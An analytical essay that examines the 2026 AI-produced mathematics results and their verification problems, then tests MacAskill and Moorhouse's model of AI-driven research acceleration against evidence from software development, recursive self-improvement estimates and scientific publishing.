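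A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the claim was formally proved even though the written argument was wrong.

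Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result needs. The closest Lean version uses five more, so it proves something weaker. In another step, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. They claim only that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

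They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and a careful person can still compare a particular paper with its code. They had to make this comparison by hand for the mismatches they report, and they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

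The forced version of the problem is probably solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three who found the mismatches, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The strongest evidence is therefore for the Lean proof, which people find hardest to read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, checked its axioms and confirmed that it stated Clay's versions C and D.

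On 11 September Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Under its rules, Clay considers a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day OpenAI announced it, Clay couldn't consider it before September 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

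On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup without an outside force, which is the more natural case to ask about. According to Hindustan Times, they hadn't yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts created the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Only 42% of its 372 results had a complete formal proof, so people would have to check more than 200 by reading. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

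The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist needs two working weeks to check one result. Checking the results without formal proofs would then take one person more than eight years, and each would take over 25 times as long to check as to produce. A hundred specialists could finish in about a month, but few people know any one of these subjects well enough, and they have their own research to do.

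Errors can also spread from one manuscript to the next. A single wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problem in an internal audit. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from corrected proofs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have released the formally verified results first.

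Even a correct proof may not be worth a specialist's time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

Confirmed results are harder to count than withdrawn ones, because a mathematician who reads a paper and finds no mistake doesn't usually announce it. At least one of the most important claims now has independent support. OpenAI's model had produced a claimed proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. Alpöge's proof shows that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the weaker form must also be true. This doesn't confirm OpenAI's argument, which mathematicians would still need to check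 before using its methods elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that those who have studied it found many familiar ideas, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says people had "toyed with" but never put together.

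## A century of technology in a decade: testing one estimate

None of the mathematical results of 2026 has brought a technology closer yet, and AlphaFold has sped up research on proteins but hasn't clearly made any medicine available sooner. Individual cases can't show how fast technology as a whole might advance if AI did much of the thinking in research. Estimating that requires a model of how research leads to growth, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give one in the notes to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

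Their estimate starts from the point at which AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers, which they expect within two decades. Over the next ten years, they think technology would probably advance as far as it would in a century at the average pace of the past hundred years.

### The growth calculation

The model is a single equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

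- $A$ is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and capital. $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate.
- $S$ is research effort, counted as an effective number of researchers.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- $\lambda$ measures how much researchers get in each other's way, for example by making the same discovery twice. At $\lambda = 1$ they wouldn't at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75.
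- $\beta$ measures the fishing-out effect, or how quickly discoveries get harder as technology improves. They use 2.4, from Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy.

Growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. This happens when $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so technology should improve by $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year.

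A century in a decade requires ten times that rate. To get there at once, $S^{0.75}$ has to be ten times as large, so effort has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75} \approx 21.5$. Technology then improves ten times as fast, so discoveries also get harder ten times as fast, and effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up. Over the decade, total research effort rises by a factor of

$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620.$$

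This is where MacAskill and Moorhouse get their figure of 600-fold, which means that effort nearly doubles every year.

The figure is somewhat low because it adds the 40% once a year, whereas the equation describes continuous growth. Correcting for this raises the total to a little over 1,000. Research effort is unlikely to jump 21.5-fold all at once. If it grows by the same percentage each year of the decade, the equation gives these results.

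| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (the usual 4% a year) | 10 |
| 10-fold | 20 |
| 100-fold | 43 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 |
| 10,000-fold | 126 |
| 10 million-fold | 280 |

A full century takes a rise of about 2,700-fold. The difference between 600 and 2,700 hardly matters to the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a far larger increase. In their conservative scenario, developers can't make training runs bigger, but each year their algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years.

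That projection assumes that doubling computing power, or halving what each AI model needs, is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Nobody has tested this over such a range. The two growth rates also depend on each other, since companies would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. But even if the projection is a thousand times too high, the rise would still be 10,000-fold, which is more than enough in this model.

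### When AI solves problems that more people would not have solved

The model treats AI as additional ordinary researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think AI will be limited to that, and they list advantages such as expertise in many fields at once. They also estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. But the model's equation has no term for problems that AI could solve and additional people could not.

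The AlphaFold comparison also shows how hard such a term would be to measure. Eighty years' worth of protein structures didn't advance biology by 80 years, because researchers still had to find out what many of the proteins do.

Suppose AI could take a fixed stock of stalled problems worth 20 years of ordinary progress and solve them in five years. Technology would improve by about 6.25% a year for those five years, five times the usual rate. Growth would then fall back to 1.25% or slightly less, because more advanced technology is harder to improve. Technology would end up about 28% better than it would have been. This one-off gain could still be very valuable.

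The total is larger if solutions open up further problems. If each solved problem leads on average to $r$ new ones that AI can also solve, a stock of $N$ problems eventually yields

$$N + rN + r^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

solutions, as long as $r$ is less than 1. At $r = 0.5$ the stock is worth twice its original size, and at $r = 0.9$ ten times. At $r = 1$ or above it never runs out. The value of $r$ probably varies a great deal between fields. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture led to several further results within months, whereas the improvement in professional Go players' moves levelled off in less than two years. Nobody has measured $r$ for problems that matter to technology.

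In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, even a permanent improvement in how well people do research gives only a one-off gain. Suppose AI doubled $\alpha$ forever while research effort kept growing at 4% a year. Technological growth would double at first, then slow as discoveries got harder. Technology would be about eight years ahead of its old path after a decade, and would never get more than about 23 years ahead.

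Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster or if $\beta$ falls. Halving $\beta$ to 1.2, for example, would raise long-run growth from 1.25% to 2.5% a year. New research routes therefore matter more than single answers, because $\beta$ could stay lower if AI kept supplying new routes.

### Thinking faster while experiments take as long as before

Imagine a project that takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half on experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes six months, so it goes only twice as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

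$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If thinking takes half of a project's time ($f = 0.5$), thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and still faster thinking can't make it more than twice as fast. The project can go ten times as fast only if thinking originally took at least 90% of the time, or if the experiments also take less time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments by splitting research effort into thinking, $C$, and physical work and equipment, $P$:

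$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}.$$

The 0.7 comes from US data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. If the physical part doesn't grow, a 620-fold rise in $S$ requires thinking to grow by a factor of $620^{1/0.7} \approx 9{,}800$. They therefore raise their requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. Starting from 2,700 instead of 620 gives about 80,000, which doesn't change the conclusion.

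But this formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Many economists treat the two as poor substitutes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe a line of work, going back to Michael Kremer in 1993, in which the weakest task in a chain limits the output of the whole chain. Completely automating some of the tasks then gives only a finite gain.

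The next table shows how much depends on this. The middle column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula with $P$ held constant. The last column assumes that every project needs both thinking and experiments, and that experiments take 30% of the time at the start.

| Rise in thinking | Effective research effort if thinking can replace experiments | Effective research effort if every project needs both |
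|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000-fold | 126 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 million-fold | 79,000 times | 3.3 times |

Under the second assumption, no amount of AI thinking would produce a century of technology in a decade unless people also did more experiments or needed fewer of them.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that the overall speed of technological progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise it even if medicine made no progress. If half of research went only twice as fast, the other half would have to go 18 times as fast for the average to reach ten. But they acknowledge in a note that a sector that improves very quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, as US agriculture did, because people don't buy much more food when it gets cheaper. A great deal of progress in pure mathematics might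 also add very little to what an economy can produce.

Their reply about the experiments themselves is stronger. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and analysing them. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and people could move into laboratory work until robots took over. In the year-long project, making thinking instant and cutting experiment time by four-fifths would give the full tenfold speed-up.

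Cuts of that size are plausible where researchers now rely on trial and error. For example, a simulation took minutes to do what had taken radio engineers weeks, and the chips it designed worked. Such cuts are much less plausible for a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. Simulations also need accurate models, and for cells and patients these mostly don't exist yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a more pessimistic version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first do the work that can proceed in parallel, and eventually have to wait for experiments that can only happen one after another. Growth then rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to growth. A ten million-fold increase makes growth 13 times as fast, but this leaves out the fishing-out effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede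 that with it, the case "no longer seems clear". Including the effect at their own value of $\beta$, with effort rising steadily through the decade, gives about 38 years of progress in ten, well short of a century's worth.

Their conclusion therefore depends much less on the size of the AI workforce than on how well thinking can replace experiments, and they have little direct evidence on that question.

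### Software: far more code, slightly more releases

Software development is a favourable test because it needs no laboratory and AI is unusually good at it. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

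| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the first includes agents that work alone. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

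Developers still have to review the code, test it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink at each stage to estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula has an elasticity of 1. At any elasticity below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits how much can be produced. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the same 70–30 split between thinking and experiments, unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort by only about 50%. This is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from software development rather than laboratory science, but it is far below 1.

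More software also hasn't led to more use of it. The researchers studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. It's unclear from the data whether the additional apps are poor or people take time to discover good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI may help more.

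Later figures show the same rise in activity. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public development activity on GitHub grew in 99% of the 184 economies with data, and that there are now about 1.1 million public AGENTS.md files, which give instructions to coding agents. It cautions that such counts don't establish how much more usable software people have produced.

These effects come from putting new tools into old ways of working. Mert Demirer told Eastwood that firms could use smaller teams and move people to the stages where work piles up. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and if software firms adapt faster, the effect on releases should grow. The agents may also take over more of the reviewing and testing. The 30% is therefore a poor guide to what AI will eventually do for software, though it is good evidence that a large gain in one task can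 produce a small gain in output for years.

### Does AI research feed itself?

A lasting acceleration seems most likely in AI research, because the AI it produces can do more of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI could keep speeding up progress in its own software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether this has already begun in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

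They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep improving faster and faster without any more people or computer chips. This depends on a loop with three steps:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Both have recently tripled each year, so tripling the effort should eventually triple the efficiency.
2. More efficient algorithms make better models. Tripling the efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests.
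3. Better models add to research effort.

The loop sustains itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort again. This requires each point to add about 15%.

The best evidence on the third step is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point added about 9% to productivity ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). At that rate, seven points raise research effort less than twofold, not threefold, and the loop fades. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would put the gain per point at only 2 to 4%.

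A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% a point, each improvement in algorithms leads to another about 0.56 times as large (on a logarithmic scale), which leads to another, and so on. Together with the original improvement, these add up to about 2.3 times its size. This is the same sum as for stalled problems that open further ones, with $r = 0.56$. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and adds that companies that learn from one another could have a self-sustaining loop between them even if no single company does.

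The 15% threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models, or 2.5-fold for the largest, up to 10-fold. If research effort is still tripling each year, the threshold would be about 18% at 2.5-fold and about 7% at 10-fold, which is below the engineers' 9%. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%. The gain per point seems to be rising as models improve. So the calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, or firmly establish that there isn't one now.

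AI research also relies on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If AI systems propose ideas faster than the company can test them, chips become the bottleneck.

AI may also improve some algorithms much more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Once AI has made gains like this, further progress depends on the algorithms it can't improve as easily. The spurt is a one-off gain, though it looks like a lasting acceleration while it is happening.

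An acceleration within AI research might not spread far beyond it either. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, and they expect solutions to old mathematical puzzles alongside slow progress in messier fields. The results of 2026 fit that expectation well. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

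### More papers, and whether they add up to progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that more research always means more progress, even if the gain is less than proportional. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt this. In 2025 they argued that AI could slow science by helping researchers produce more papers.

The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed level or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the volume itself is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so when too many papers appear, they keep to the well-known ones and unusual ideas get less attention. Universities also reward long lists of publications, which makes it risky to spend years on a single hard question. If so, using AI to write papers faster would do little to speed up progress, because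 these limits would remain.

They also expect more errors. Machine learning had already led to mistakes in over 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots became common. A review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found no tool fit for clinical use. Few reviewers check the code behind a paper, and researchers don't lose customers when a paper is wrong.

The evidence that science has slowed is weaker than the evidence that the number of papers has grown. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on the disputed decline in disruptive papers. They also mention that 90% of the work that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 was from the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% in 2015. That may mean there are fewer great discoveries, or only that more of them are waiting for a prize. If attention is what limits science, AI could help with that too, because it can read every paper in a field.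 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI tools for finding errors could be useful.

Newer evidence supports their main distinction between output and progress. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, on a slightly narrower range of topics. Demirer and colleagues cite a study that found new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts were a more serious contribution than most of those books, but specialists still have a long backlog of them to check. Formal proofs can shorten that work in mathematics, but most other sciences have no equivalent.

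In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, this concern amounts to a lower value of $\lambda$. If research effort still grows ten million-fold in a decade, and $\beta is adjusted for each $\lambda$ so that the model still fits past growth, then $\lambda = 0.3$ gives about 118 years of progress and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives about 24, before any allowance for experiments. An excess of mediocre research would have to be very wasteful to prevent a large acceleration by itself. For AI to slow science down, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, $\lambda$ would have to be negative, meaning that each additional paper would do more harm by making good ideas harder to find than good by adding new ones.
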